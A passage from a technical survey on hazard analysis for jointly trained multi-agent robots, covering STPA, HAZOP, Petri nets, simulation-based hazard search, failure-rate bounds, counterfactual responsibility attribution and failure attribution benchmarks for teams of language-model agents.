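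Baumgart and Punnekkat consider the results useful but incomplete. They argue that STPA cannot find situations that involve a combination of actions, cascading failures or changes of state, because it examines one control action at a time. The machines may disagree about the current state, seemingly correct messages may lead to a deadlock, and a machine may be unable to reach the safe state its designers intended.

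The objection is too strong in one respect, because in Leveson and Thomas's version the context of an unsafe control action can include another controller's state and earlier actions. A single entry can therefore describe a combination, such as "Robot 1 crosses while robot 2 is crossing from the other side." Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to examine what each controller assumes about the others. But basic STPA relies on the analyst to think of the right context, which is unreliable when several controllers work together, and STPA-Teaming exists for that reason.

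Baumgart and Punnekkat's own remedy is to add a Petri net model of the machines' states. A Petri net consists of places that can hold tokens and transitions that move the tokens. A transition can occur only if each place that feeds it holds a token. At the doorway, one token could stand for the free square on the left of the door and another for the free square on the right. Robot 1 takes the left token and then needs the right one, while Robot 2 does the reverse. If both have taken their first token, no transition can occur, and a program that explores the net will report a deadlock, even though each robot's individual moves are correct.

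The net can show that a deadlock is possible, but not how often a learned policy will cause it. Someone also has to build the net, and a neural network does not contain an explicit list of states and transitions to build it from. For robots, a cautious analyst could include every move the hardware allows. The net would then cover whatever the robots learn, but would also contain many deadlocks that the trained policies never reach.

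The static nature of an STPA is a more serious problem for robots that learn than it is at a quarry, because retraining can change how a robot behaves overnight. The losses, hazards and constraints remain valid because they do not depend on the policy. For example, "robot 1 must not enter while another robot is crossing" applies to every policy. The loss scenarios do depend on the policy, so the team has to review them after each retraining. A new robot, a second door or a new type of message changes the control structure, and the team then has to redo the analysis from that step onward.

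STPA is also harder when the agents have different owners. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) uses STPA for vehicles that depend on each other but may come from different companies. Two vendors whose robots share a doorway could likewise agree on losses, hazards and constraints without disclosing their policies. But to complete the loss scenarios, each would need to know what the other's robots observe and how they were trained.

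### Choosing a method

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causal scenarios that fault trees, HAZOP and related methods found, and many that they missed, with much less time and effort. They also say that in some cases, analysts examined a system without knowing that it had been in an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. But Leveson and Thomas developed and promoted the method, and they support their claims with a general reference to workshop presentations, not with figures.

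Other evidence is consistent with part of this. Baumgart and Punnekkat obtained a broader list of critical situations than they would expect from failure-based methods, but most of the hazards concerned communication. Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA can reveal hazards that arise even when every component works properly. They did not compare it with other methods, and point out that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

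Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two other systems methods to analyse an AI coding agent inside a company. They ruled out fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA on methodological grounds before they began, so their study does not test whether STPA finds more than those methods do. STPA mainly revealed delays, such as a stop command that comes after the harm. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how normal variations in everyday work can add up, revealed safeguards that weaken gradually while every control works as designed. A similar drift could occur in a warehouse if each retraining sent slightly more traffic through the same door.

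Carlucci and colleagues also expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same material. A comparison with one team per method therefore cannot separate the method's effect from the team's. A fair test for MARL would give several teams the same group of agents, assign the methods at random, and count how many deviations each team predicted before anyone ran the agents together. None of the comparisons above involved jointly trained agents.

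Each method needs different information, so a team can use them in sequence. The team could first use STPA to identify the other robot's position as necessary feedback. It could then use HAZOP to apply "late", "less" and "other than" to that feedback, and FMEA to list the ways the sensor that supplies it might break.

| Situation | Method to start with | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
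| The team knows the intended use but has no detailed design | STPA | It needs only losses and a rough control structure | Results depend on how the analyst draws the system |
| The team knows the robots' motors, sensors and computers | FMEA | It covers the failures of each part | It misses a deadlock in which no part fails |
| The team needs the probability of one known event | Fault tree | It combines the probabilities of the causes | Training can make the causes depend on each other |
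| The team has drafted rewards, observations and messages | HAZOP | Guide words vary each design choice | A missing parameter stays missing |
| Several agents share a doorway, a radio channel or a task | STPA with combinations of actions | It covers actions that are unsafe only together | The number of combinations grows quickly, and pruning can remove a hazardous one |
| The order of moves or messages matters | STPA with a Petri net | A program can search the states for deadlocks | Somebody has to model what a learned policy may do |
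| The team has a trained policy but cannot read its rules | RL-STPA | Tests take the place of the missing control logic | Published results cover one agent, and none after retraining |

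## Searching simulations for hazardous joint behaviour

An engineer can analyse the doorway on paper and list the hazard "robot 1 crosses while robot 2 is crossing from the other side". This analysis does not depend on which policies the robots use, so it cannot show whether the two policies about to enter service will ever do this, or how often. Nobody can determine that by inspecting the trained networks either, so someone has to run the policies together.

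Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling argue in *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation* (Stepney, Polack and Welch, 2008) that emergent behaviour can be observed only while a system runs, and that formally checking a whole multi-agent model is often impossible or impractical. They propose checking each agent formally and studying the group by simulation. Their view is too pessimistic for the doorway, where counting squares predicts the deadlock, but nobody can do that count for twenty robots whose moves depend on everything they have observed so far.

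The analysis on paper is still necessary, because a simulated building contains only the doors, faults and people that somebody put into it. *Agent based modelling and mental simulation for resilience engineering in air transport* (2018) therefore has both a qualitative phase, in which analysts reason through a model by hand, and a quantitative one. Chambers (2025) lists deadlock in complex environments among the problems of automated guided vehicles, and recommends robust simulation environments in response. That source is a presentation for the UK's Health and Safety Executive and does not necessarily reflect its policy.

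The engineer first turns each hazard into a condition that a program can measure, then decides what to vary and runs the policies together. Further runs concentrate on the cases that came closest to the hazard. The engineer must also check that the simulator is accurate enough for the results to be meaningful.

### Measuring the hazard

In *Studying Aviation Incidents by Agent-based Simulation and Analysis*, Bosse and Mogles (2013) simulated a runway incursion, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway it should not be on. They varied the model's parameters to produce different scenarios and used a program to check properties of each run. The doorway simulation needs the same kind of check because thousands of runs are too many for people to watch.

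Let $B$ be the longest unbroken period, in seconds, during which at least one robot waits in or at the doorway and no robot gets through. The hazard occurs when $B > 10$. This definition covers the original deadlock, as well as a robot with a flat battery and two overcautious robots that wait on either side of a free door.

The program should store $B$, not just whether it exceeded ten. Runs with $B = 9$ and $B = 0$ both pass, but only the first suggests where to look next. The other hazard from the STPA, a robot within half a metre of a person, needs its own measure, such as the smallest distance during the run. Both measures must use the true positions in the simulator. If the program read the robots' own sensor data, an injected sensor fault could hide the hazard it had caused.

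### Choosing what to vary

Most of the candidates come from the HAZOP and STPA tables. For agents that learn, the list must also include the other agents' policies. The following settings are examples.

| What to vary | At the doorway | What a careless test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | The other robot's position is one square off, or stops updating | A frozen reading looks the same as a robot that is standing still |
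| Message faults | Up to 20% of announcements get lost | Losses in a burst leave a robot uninformed for longer than the same number of scattered losses |
| Delays | Positions are zero to five steps old | Delays that change during a run |
| Unfamiliar partners | Policies from other training runs or another vendor | Partners that all learned the same habit |
| Retrained partners | Last month's policy meets this month's | Mixed teams during a gradual update |
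| Team size | Two, three or five robots share the door | A queue that blocks the way back out |

Small changes are worth testing because they can cause large failures. Paunovski and colleagues cite a distributed application in which a slightly slower response from a database server could bring down the whole service. A team that tested only delays of zero and five steps could miss a similar failure that starts at two.

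With four settings for each row, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, not counting changes to the floor plan or starting positions. The engineer therefore needs ways to choose which combinations to run and to interpret the results.

### Rules from simulated accidents

A group at the University of York developed a method for both tasks. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) applied machine learning to simulations of a military system made up of many autonomous components, because analysts struggle to know in advance which of a system's many measurable features matter for safety. Alexander wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject in 2007 and published a further paper with Kelly in 2013. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly set out the method's steps in the 2008 workshop proceedings.

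The York team's example of the problem is a reconnaissance aircraft that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends on which other units are nearby, what procedures they follow and whether their crews expect the enemy or a ceasefire.

The analysts first build a multi-agent model and list the accidents of concern. They then derive deviations, such as the loss of a radio. Some of these come from applying five guide words to a six-part description of an agent, much as in a HAZOP. The simulator runs different combinations of deviations and logs what happens. A learning algorithm then builds a decision tree, whose yes-or-no questions about the deviations lead to a prediction of an accident or none. People can read each path through the tree as a rule.

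To limit the number of runs, the York team give each deviation a probability and skip any combination that is too improbable. Their threshold, one in ten million per year of operation, comes from the nuclear industry. Suppose there are ten deviations, each with a probability of 1 in 100 per run, and the team skips any combination rarer than 1 in 100,000, a much higher threshold used here for simplicity. Of the 1,024 combinations, only the run without deviations, the ten single deviations and the 45 pairs remain. Any three deviations together have a probability of about one in a million, so the simulator never runs them.

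That saving holds only if the deviations are independent. If a single faulty software update can delay positions, drop messages and change a partner's policy, all three together are as likely as the faulty update. A MARL team should therefore give each such common cause its own entry in the list of deviations.

The York team illustrates the format of a rule with an example, which is not a finding, in which the loss of radio communication on aircraft 1 causes it to collide with aircraft 2. The team reports that two case studies, one hypothetical and one supplied by industry, produced "some interesting hazards", and says the work needs repeating in a real development project. The evidence for the method is therefore promising but thin. The team also says the method can handle agents controlled by neural networks, but its account gives no results for agents trained together.

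Although the example rule contains the word "causes", the learning algorithm finds associations, and Alexander and colleagues describe its output as "potential causal relationships". A made-up test at the doorway shows the difference. Blockages occur in 30% of runs with a busy timetable and 2% of runs with a quiet one, and delayed positions have no effect. However, the testers have put most of the delays into the busy runs:

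| | Runs with delayed positions | Blocked | Runs without delay | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy timetable | 400 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
| Quiet timetable | 100 | 2 | 400 | 8 |
| Total | 500 | 122 (24.4%) | 500 | 38 (7.6%) |

If the algorithm has no data on the timetable, it will learn that delays triple the rate of blockages. An engineer who believed this rule would buy faster radios and see no improvement. The team can easily test the rule in simulation by assigning delays at random, or by repeating each run with and without the delay while keeping everything else the same. Counterfactual attribution builds on such repeats. Passing this test shows only that the delay affects blockages in the simulator. It does not explain how a late reading leads to a blocked door.

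### Which hazards a simulation can represent

In *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013) examined how many known air traffic hazards a multi-agent simulation can represent. They started from a database of more than 4,000 hazards, most of them from brainstorming sessions with pilots, controllers and other experts. Removing duplicates and study-specific details left 525 general hazards, and they worked on a random half of these.

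For each hazard, a team of analysts reasoned about whether existing building blocks for agent models could represent it. One building block describes the failure modes of a technical system, for example, and another describes human error. Blom and colleagues then added more building blocks in two stages:

| Building blocks | Represented well | Represented partly | Not represented |
|---|---|---|---|
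| 13 already in use for air traffic safety studies | 58% | 11% | 30% |
| 11 more from research on human performance | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| 14 more for the remaining hazards | 92% | 6% | Less than 3% |

The final set of 38 building blocks covers over 97% of the hazards at least partly. But the last 14 were created for the same hazards they were then counted as covering, and ten of the 38 apply to only one hazard each. Blom and colleagues kept the other half of the hazards for a later validation, where coverage could well be lower. The figure also rests on the analysts' reasoning rather than on simulation runs, so it means that these hazards could be built into a model, not that a simulation would find 97% of the accidents they lead to.

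The most widely used building block, needed for 41% of the hazards, records what each agent has registered about the others' state. Blom and colleagues compare how errors spread between agents to a game in which people whisper a sentence from one to the next. For MARL, this is a strong reason to simulate each robot's outdated or incorrect information separately from the true state. A simulator that gives every robot perfect position data leaves out what those hazards depend on.

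Downes (2013), in *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, linked simulation directly to a HAZOP. A questionnaire given to people with relevant expertise suggested that the quality of an analysis depends on the participants' experience, so Downes proposed supplementing their judgement with Monte Carlo simulation, which uses many runs with randomly chosen conditions. The results update a Bayesian model of the causes and effects that the HAZOP team expects.

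Suppose the team believes that a late position report leads to a blockage in 10% of cases, and gives this belief the weight of ten observed runs. If 12 of 50 simulated runs then end in a blockage, the updated estimate is

$$\frac{1 + 12}{10 + 50} \approx 22\%.$$

The estimate depends on how much weight a team gives its own opinion. If the team weighted its opinion as heavily as 1,000 runs, it would arrive at 10.7%, and the simulation would barely have changed its estimate.

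Downes also used a Lyapunov exponent, λ, to flag possible emergent behaviour. It measures how quickly two almost identical runs drift apart. An initial difference $d_0$ grows to roughly $d_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, so with λ = 0.5 per second, one centimetre becomes about 1.5 metres in ten seconds. Conditions with a high λ need more runs. This method would miss the doorway deadlock, because slightly different runs can all end with the same two robots motionless at the same door. The gap between those runs shrinks, so the system looks stable by this measure.

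### Four ways to search

A grid search runs every combination of a few chosen values. It is easy to explain and repeat, but it can miss a problem that occurs only in a narrow range of values. Suppose the doorway robots block each other only when they start at equal distances from the door. A grid that varies the difference in distance from −5 to 5 in steps of two includes −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, but not zero.

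Random search avoids this problem. If all eleven differences from −5 to 5 are equally likely, the chance that 20 random runs miss zero is (10/11)²⁰, or about 15%, and it falls quickly with more runs. Random search needs many more runs when several conditions have to coincide. A blockage that needs four independent conditions, each present in one run out of ten, occurs on average in one run out of 10,000.

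Guided search uses the results so far to choose the next runs. It needs a graded measure such as $B$, which can rank one run as closer to failure than another even when both pass. *Testing Method for Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution Using Agent-Based Simulation and Multi-Objective Search* (Zou, Alexander and McDermid, 2016) compared guided search with random search on ORCA-3D, a collision-avoidance algorithm for drones. ORCA-3D is not learned, but it depends on cooperation. When two drones are on course to collide, each makes at least half of the change in velocity needed to avoid the collision, on the assumption that the other will do its share.

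Zou and colleagues counted an incident when two drones came within 20 metres of each other both horizontally and vertically. Their random search of 500,000 simulated encounters, involving 2 to 11 drones, found no incidents. They remark that, on this evidence, the algorithm appeared very likely to cope with more than 11 drones.

Zou and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search with the same number of simulations. It kept the encounters that scored best on two goals, a close approach to one designated drone and a small number of drones. It then combined and altered these to produce new encounters. They favoured fewer drones because they assumed that simpler encounters are more likely in reality. Three of the five searches found incidents. In two of these, the incidents involved at least ten drones, but the third search found an incident with only four, in which the designated drone descended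 to avoid two others and met a third that was climbing.

The evolutionary search was also faster, taking roughly 210 seconds per 100,000 encounters compared with 400, because it favoured encounters with fewer drones. But two of its five searches found nothing, so a single search could have wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find. Zou and colleagues ignored incidents that did not involve the designated drone. They also tested their own Java version of ORCA-3D, so a cautious engineer would replay the four-drone encounter with the original code before blaming the algorithm.

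The engineer can extend guided search by freezing the team's policies and training one more agent as an adversary, whose reward rises with the hazard measure. In the doorway example, the adversary could control a third robot and receive a point for every second of blockage. It would probably learn to park in the doorway, and the engineer would learn nothing about the other two robots. The engineer therefore has to restrict the adversary, for instance by rewarding it only if it also completes its own deliveries on time. Alternatively, the engineer could let the adversary choose message delays within the limits that the radio's manufacturer guarantees.

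The adversary can react during a run, whereas Zou and colleagues' search fixes its encounters at the start. The adversary is therefore suited to testing policies with memory, which a badly timed sequence of small disturbances might confuse. A search that finds no blockage is hard to interpret, because the robots may be robust or the adversary's training may have failed, as training did for four of the ten seeds at the original doorway. The team also needs a new adversary after retraining its robots, because the old one learned to exploit policies that no longer exist.

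### How many clean runs are enough

Guided searches and adversaries show that a hazard is possible but not how likely it is, because they are designed to find bad cases. Zou and colleagues therefore regard random and guided search as complementary. To estimate a failure rate, the engineer needs random runs in which conditions occur as often as they do in service.

If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

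$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean runs | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The delivery drone in the RL-STPA perturbation tests completed all 20 of its flights in a light wind, but its failure rate in those conditions could still be as high as one in seven. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failures, to show the same thing.

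By this arithmetic, the 500,000 clean encounters with ORCA-3D imply a failure rate of at most about six in a million. That bound applies only to the mix of encounters that the random generator produced, so it is consistent with the four-drone incident. If two delivery routes crossed in the pattern that the evolutionary search found, the incident could occur every day.

The runs must also be independent. The doorway robots always take their most probable move, so in a simulator without randomness, 3,000 runs from the same starting positions are identical and count as only one. However many runs the team does with one trained pair, it can't infer from them how a pair trained from another random seed will behave.

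Partners multiply the work. Suppose a site updates its robots gradually, so that five versions of a policy are in service at once, and the robots work in teams of four. If the robots are interchangeable apart from their policy, the number of possible line-ups is

$$\binom{5 + 4 - 1}{4} = 70.$$

Testing all 70 line-ups at 3,000 runs each takes 210,000 runs, or about 58 hours on one computer if a run takes one second. If each robot has a fixed position or role, there are 5⁴ = 625 line-ups. Without fixed positions or roles, adding a sixth version would raise the number of line-ups from 70 to 126, while withdrawing one of the five would reduce it to 35. Limiting how many versions are in service may therefore save more testing time than using a faster simulator.

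Pooling the results can hide a bad line-up. If each of the 70 line-ups has 20 clean runs, the team can use all 1,400 to claim an average failure rate below about 0.2%, provided all line-ups are equally common. But a line-up that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing its 20 runs. It would add only 0.14 percentage points to the average, so the pooled claim could be true even if one team of robots regularly blocked the door.

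Even fast simulators are too slow for very rare events. Blom and colleagues use special Monte Carlo methods to study such events in air traffic. One common method, splitting, divides the path to the event into stages. Suppose both robots are near the door in 5% of runs, they meet in the doorway in 10% of those runs, and 2% of those meetings last longer than ten seconds. The overall probability is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. The simulator saves the situations that reach one stage and starts many new runs from them, so all three stages don't have to occur in a single run from the start. A few hundred runs per stage can then give a usable estimate if the saved situations are varied enough.

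### Checking the simulator

None of these numbers measures the difference between the simulator and the building. The York team distinguish between whether the search has found all the hazards in the model and whether the model contains all the hazards in reality. More runs help only with the first question. The team also warn that a detailed model with an attractive animation may persuade engineers that there are no hazards because none were observed.

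An additional problem in MARL is that the team often trains and tests its robots in the same simulator. For example, a grid program might always move robot 1 before robot 2, so robot 1 gets in first whenever both head for the doorway. The policies can learn to rely on this order, and the robots will then appear to share the door well in every test in that simulator. The real building has no fixed order of moves, so the robots may collide or block each other there. Testing in a second simulator, or at least with a random order of moves, would expose the problem.

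The simulator only needs to be accurate about what the hazard depends on, such as arrival times, sensor delays and what happens when two robots touch. The team can check this by replaying recorded trips in the simulator and comparing the results with the site's measurements.

Some differences will remain, and Blom and colleagues estimate how these affect the calculated risk. They consider incorrect parameter values, hazards left out of the model, errors in its structure and misunderstandings about how the designers meant the system to operate. For example, a simulator might give a blockage rate of 0.1% when the wheels slip on 2% of moves, and 0.4% when they slip on 4%. If measurements on site only show that slip lies between 1% and 4%, the team should use the 0.4% blockage rate. This adjustment works less well for hazards left out of the model because, as Blom and colleagues point out, emergent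 behaviour may then not show up in the simulation.

How accurate the simulator has to be also depends on its purpose. The York team designed their method to find hazards, and they accept errors because finding one real hazard that other methods missed makes the work worthwhile. False alarms take time, but a team can often check them directly by marking out the doorway on an empty floor and sending two real robots through it slowly, from the starting positions that failed in the simulation. A claim that blockages are rarer than 1 in 1,000 can't be checked so directly, because it relies on every clean run having been realistic.

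## Tracing a global deviation back to local causes

Suppose a search in simulation has produced a run in which the two doorway robots block each other, and the simulator has saved every state, observation and move. To decide what to change, the engineer has to find which actions caused the deadlock, which policies made those actions likely, and which design choices produced those policies. In this run, both robots try to cross at the same moment, and both policies always take the shortest path. The design choices include training each robot without a partner and leaving the other robot's position out of its observations. An engineer who identified only the actions could override one move in this run, but the robots would deadlock again in later runs.

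### Replaying the run with one change

A counterfactual test replays the recorded run with one thing changed and checks whether the deviation still occurs. If robot 1 moves aside for two steps before it reaches the door, robot 2 gets through and both robots arrive. Both also arrive if robot 2 moves aside instead. The deviation therefore depended on both robots' decisions to cross. Testing only robot 1's decision would have seemed to show that robot 1 alone was at fault.

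The result also depends on which time step the engineer changes. Suppose the robots have met, and the replay makes robot 1 back off for one step. Robot 2 moves forward one square, robot 1's policy sends it forward again, and the two are stuck one square further along. An engineer who tested only single-move changes from the meeting onward would find no cause.

Chance events complicate the replay. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a Dec-POMDP gives the probability of each next state, but not what would have happened in one particular run. They therefore rewrite every random step as a fixed function with a separate noise term:

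$$S_t = g(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $A_{t-1}$ is the joint action before it, and $U_t$ is the noise. The replay keeps the noise from the recorded run, replaces one action and recalculates everything that follows, including the other agents' responses.

Different functions can produce the same probabilities but different results when a run is replayed with one move changed. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 10% of its moves, and they slipped on the move that the engineer wants to change. One simulator draws a single random number per step, so the replacement move slips too. Another draws a separate number for each direction, so the replacement move has only a 10% chance of slipping. Ordinary runs would not show which simulator matches the building. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the function and the noise are fully known. Their experiments use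 Gumbel-Max models, a class of functions that excludes one kind of implausible result.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Actual causation concerns what caused one specific event, rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. The simplest definition comes from law. A set of actions is a but-for cause if the event would not have happened without them, and if no smaller part of the set meets that condition.

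This definition gives odd answers when agents react to earlier events. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an assassin poisons a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to add poison at a later opportunity if the water is still clean. Changing only the first action does not save the victim, because the assassin then adds poison at the second opportunity. The but-for cause therefore includes the assassin's later decision not to add poison, even though that decision harmed nobody.

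A definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solves this by allowing the test to hold other actions at their recorded values. With the later decision held fixed, the first poisoning is the cause. But holding actions fixed can also blame the wrong action. In a second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If the assassin's choice is held fixed, moving the antidote to the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. An engineer makes the same mistake by changing robot 1's route and replaying robot 2's recorded moves when robot 2 would have seen the change and reacted.

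Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of actual cause that accounts for what each agent knew. They start with a but-for cause and compare the recorded run with one in which those actions are changed. The actual cause consists of the actions that agents chose with the same information in both runs, while the remaining actions become a contingency, a condition under which the cause makes a difference.

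Hana Chockler and Halpern turned actual causes into a degree of responsibility. If a cause and its contingency contain $k$ actions in total, and $m$ of the actions in the cause belong to agent $i$, then

$$\text{responsibility of } i = \max \frac{m}{k},$$

where the maximum covers all the actual causes that involve the agent. At the doorway, counting each decision to cross as one action, changing either robot's decision is enough. Each robot therefore has a responsibility of 1/1 = 1, and the two figures do not have to add up to 1. Suppose instead that two robots park side by side in a wide doorway, and a cart needs the full width. Moving one robot would not help, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

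The formula can assign an agent less responsibility for having a worse policy. An assassin who would have tried again has a responsibility of 1/2, while one who would have tried only once has a responsibility of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this effect by leaving the agent's own contingency actions out of $k$. They also average over many actual causes instead of using only the largest fraction, since an agent with more ways to prevent the outcome had more power over it.

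They compared the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two agents played against two opponents, and the definitions had to explain why the agents failed to win. In one five-round game, every player bid the value of each prize and the game ended in a draw. Even this game had 19 combinations of an actual cause, an alternative action and a contingency. In games where the agents took 12 actions in total, judged by the new definition, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two of those actions as causes in at least half of the games, and the but-for definition wrongly counted at least three. Correcting such errors changed the agents' responsibilities, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the formula.

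These figures show how much the result depends on the definition, but they do not show which definition would best help an engineer repair a system. The agents followed simple handwritten rules, so the experiment does not cover jointly trained policies. The search tried every alternative action up to a limited number of changes, which would take too long for a large team. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which focuses on the more promising alternatives.

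### Effects that pass through other agents

Even a correct replay can make the wrong agent look responsible. Suppose robot 1 took the left aisle and met robot 2 at the door. In the replay, robot 1 takes the right aisle and both robots arrive. The right aisle may be a better route, or robot 2 may have seen robot 1 in the right aisle and waited. In the second case, robot 2's policy is the one that needs to be examined.

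Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate the two explanations with a third run:

| Run | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Takes the left aisle | Makes its recorded moves |
| Alternative | Takes the right aisle, then follows its policy | Responds according to its policy |
| Mixed | Repeats its recorded moves | Makes the moves it made in the alternative run |

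The agent-specific effect is the chance of success in the mixed run minus the chance in the recorded run. If both robots arrive in the mixed run, the effect through robot 2 is 1 − 0 = 1, which means robot 2's changed behaviour was enough to prevent the deadlock even with robot 1 in the left aisle. If they still deadlock, the effect is 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI agent recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician either accepts it or chooses another. From failed treatments, the researchers selected single changes of action that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician's trust in the AI was set fairly high, at 0.6, close to 40% of the selected changes to the AI's actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. In those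 cases, a different recommendation would have helped largely because the clinician would have acted differently. Someone relying on the simple replay would have concluded only that the AI had picked the wrong treatment.

To calculate such effects from data, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that more noise never leads to a lower value. They prove that the effect can be calculated under this assumption, and that there is always a model with this property that reproduces the observed probabilities. But such a model can still be wrong about the replay, as with the two simulators and the slipping wheels. In a second test environment, where six agents had to spread out over a network, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors. At the doorway, the moves up, down, left and right have no obvious order.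 An engineer with the simulator's code and its random numbers can do the three runs directly, so the assumption matters mainly for logs from a real site.

### From the action to the policy and the design

To find out which policy made a deadlock likely, the engineer can swap policies instead of actions and repeat many runs under varied conditions. The following rates of blockage are invented:

| | Robot 2 always goes first | Robot 2 always gives way |
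|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 always goes first** | 20% | 0% |
| **Robot 1 always gives way** | 0% | 5% |

If robot 2 always goes first, replacing robot 1's pushy policy with a polite one lowers the failure rate from 20% to zero. If robot 2 already gives way, the same replacement raises the failure rate from zero to 5%, because the robots now sometimes wait for each other. A policy's share of the blame therefore depends on the other robot's policy.

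To find which design choice produced a policy, the engineer has to retrain, because the reward and the observation have already shaped the policy by the time the robots run. The engineer changes one choice, trains again and compares the results. Rules that a learning algorithm finds in simulated accidents can suggest which choice to change first. Each version needs several training runs, because results also vary by chance. Suppose 8 of 10 pairs of robots deadlock with the old observation and 3 of 10 with the new one. If the change had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time.

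Testing one choice at a time can miss a pair of choices that work only together. A robot that observes its partner but trains alone never has a reason to use that observation, and one that trains with a partner it cannot observe can at best learn a fixed detour. An engineer who tried each change separately could reject both, even though together they would produce robots that yield at the right time. Difference rewards use a similar counterfactual during training by comparing the team's result with what it would have been without one agent's contribution.

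### Failure attribution in teams of language models

Much of the evidence on how well automatic methods find causes comes from teams of language-model agents that exchange text. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 such systems. Each log has a label that gives the agent responsible, the step at which it made its decisive error, and the reason. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the label gives the earliest.

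Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the error in a log. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for identifying the step, with an average accuracy of 14.2%, barely better than the roughly 12% that random guessing would average. However, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made decisive errors across the logs of one handmade system. For a designer deciding which agent to improve, that may be more useful than a diagnosis of any single run.

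Later methods are considerably more accurate. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses influence graphs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The map connects the three steps, and comparing the table with the second agent's reading of it shows that the error occurred at step 16.

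*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models without such aids. Its percentages are consistent with sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so small differences from the other results mean little.

| Method | Logs from Who&When | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 method for each measure | Average of both kinds | 53.5% | 14.2% |
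| Influence graphs with Opus 5 | Automatically generated teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Influence graphs with Opus 5 | Handmade team | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Both kinds pooled | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Opus 5 with a simple prompt | Automatically generated teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Opus 5 with a simple prompt | Handmade team | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The handmade team's logs are longer, which makes the exact step harder to find. Even DeFA picks the wrong step in almost half of the logs, although its pick is within three steps of the labeled one in 71.7% of all the logs. An engineer can use such a tool to decide where to start reading, but should replay the suspected step before changing anything.

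Zheng and colleagues also found that small language models contain more information about the error than appears in their answers. A simple classifier that used one model's internal activations found the right step in 47.6% of the automatically generated logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%.

In a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, the cause of each failure is known because it was inserted deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which this led to failure. However, the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in runs of one agent system, the reasoning text stopped after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut, and adding reasoning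 after the error lowered their accuracy by up to 99 percentage points. A MARL team that inserts faults to test its own attribution method could have the same problem, for example if the simulator writes a different log entry after each inserted fault.

### What a single label leaves out

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 logs in Who&When and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. In many runs several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the most serious mistake. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the published labels don't show the initial disagreement.

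In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs, and kept their disagreements. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone had marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of what the agents should have done, or in safety analysis terms, different global specifications. An expert who expects the agents to search the web first will object to an early attempt to write code, while another may find it acceptable.

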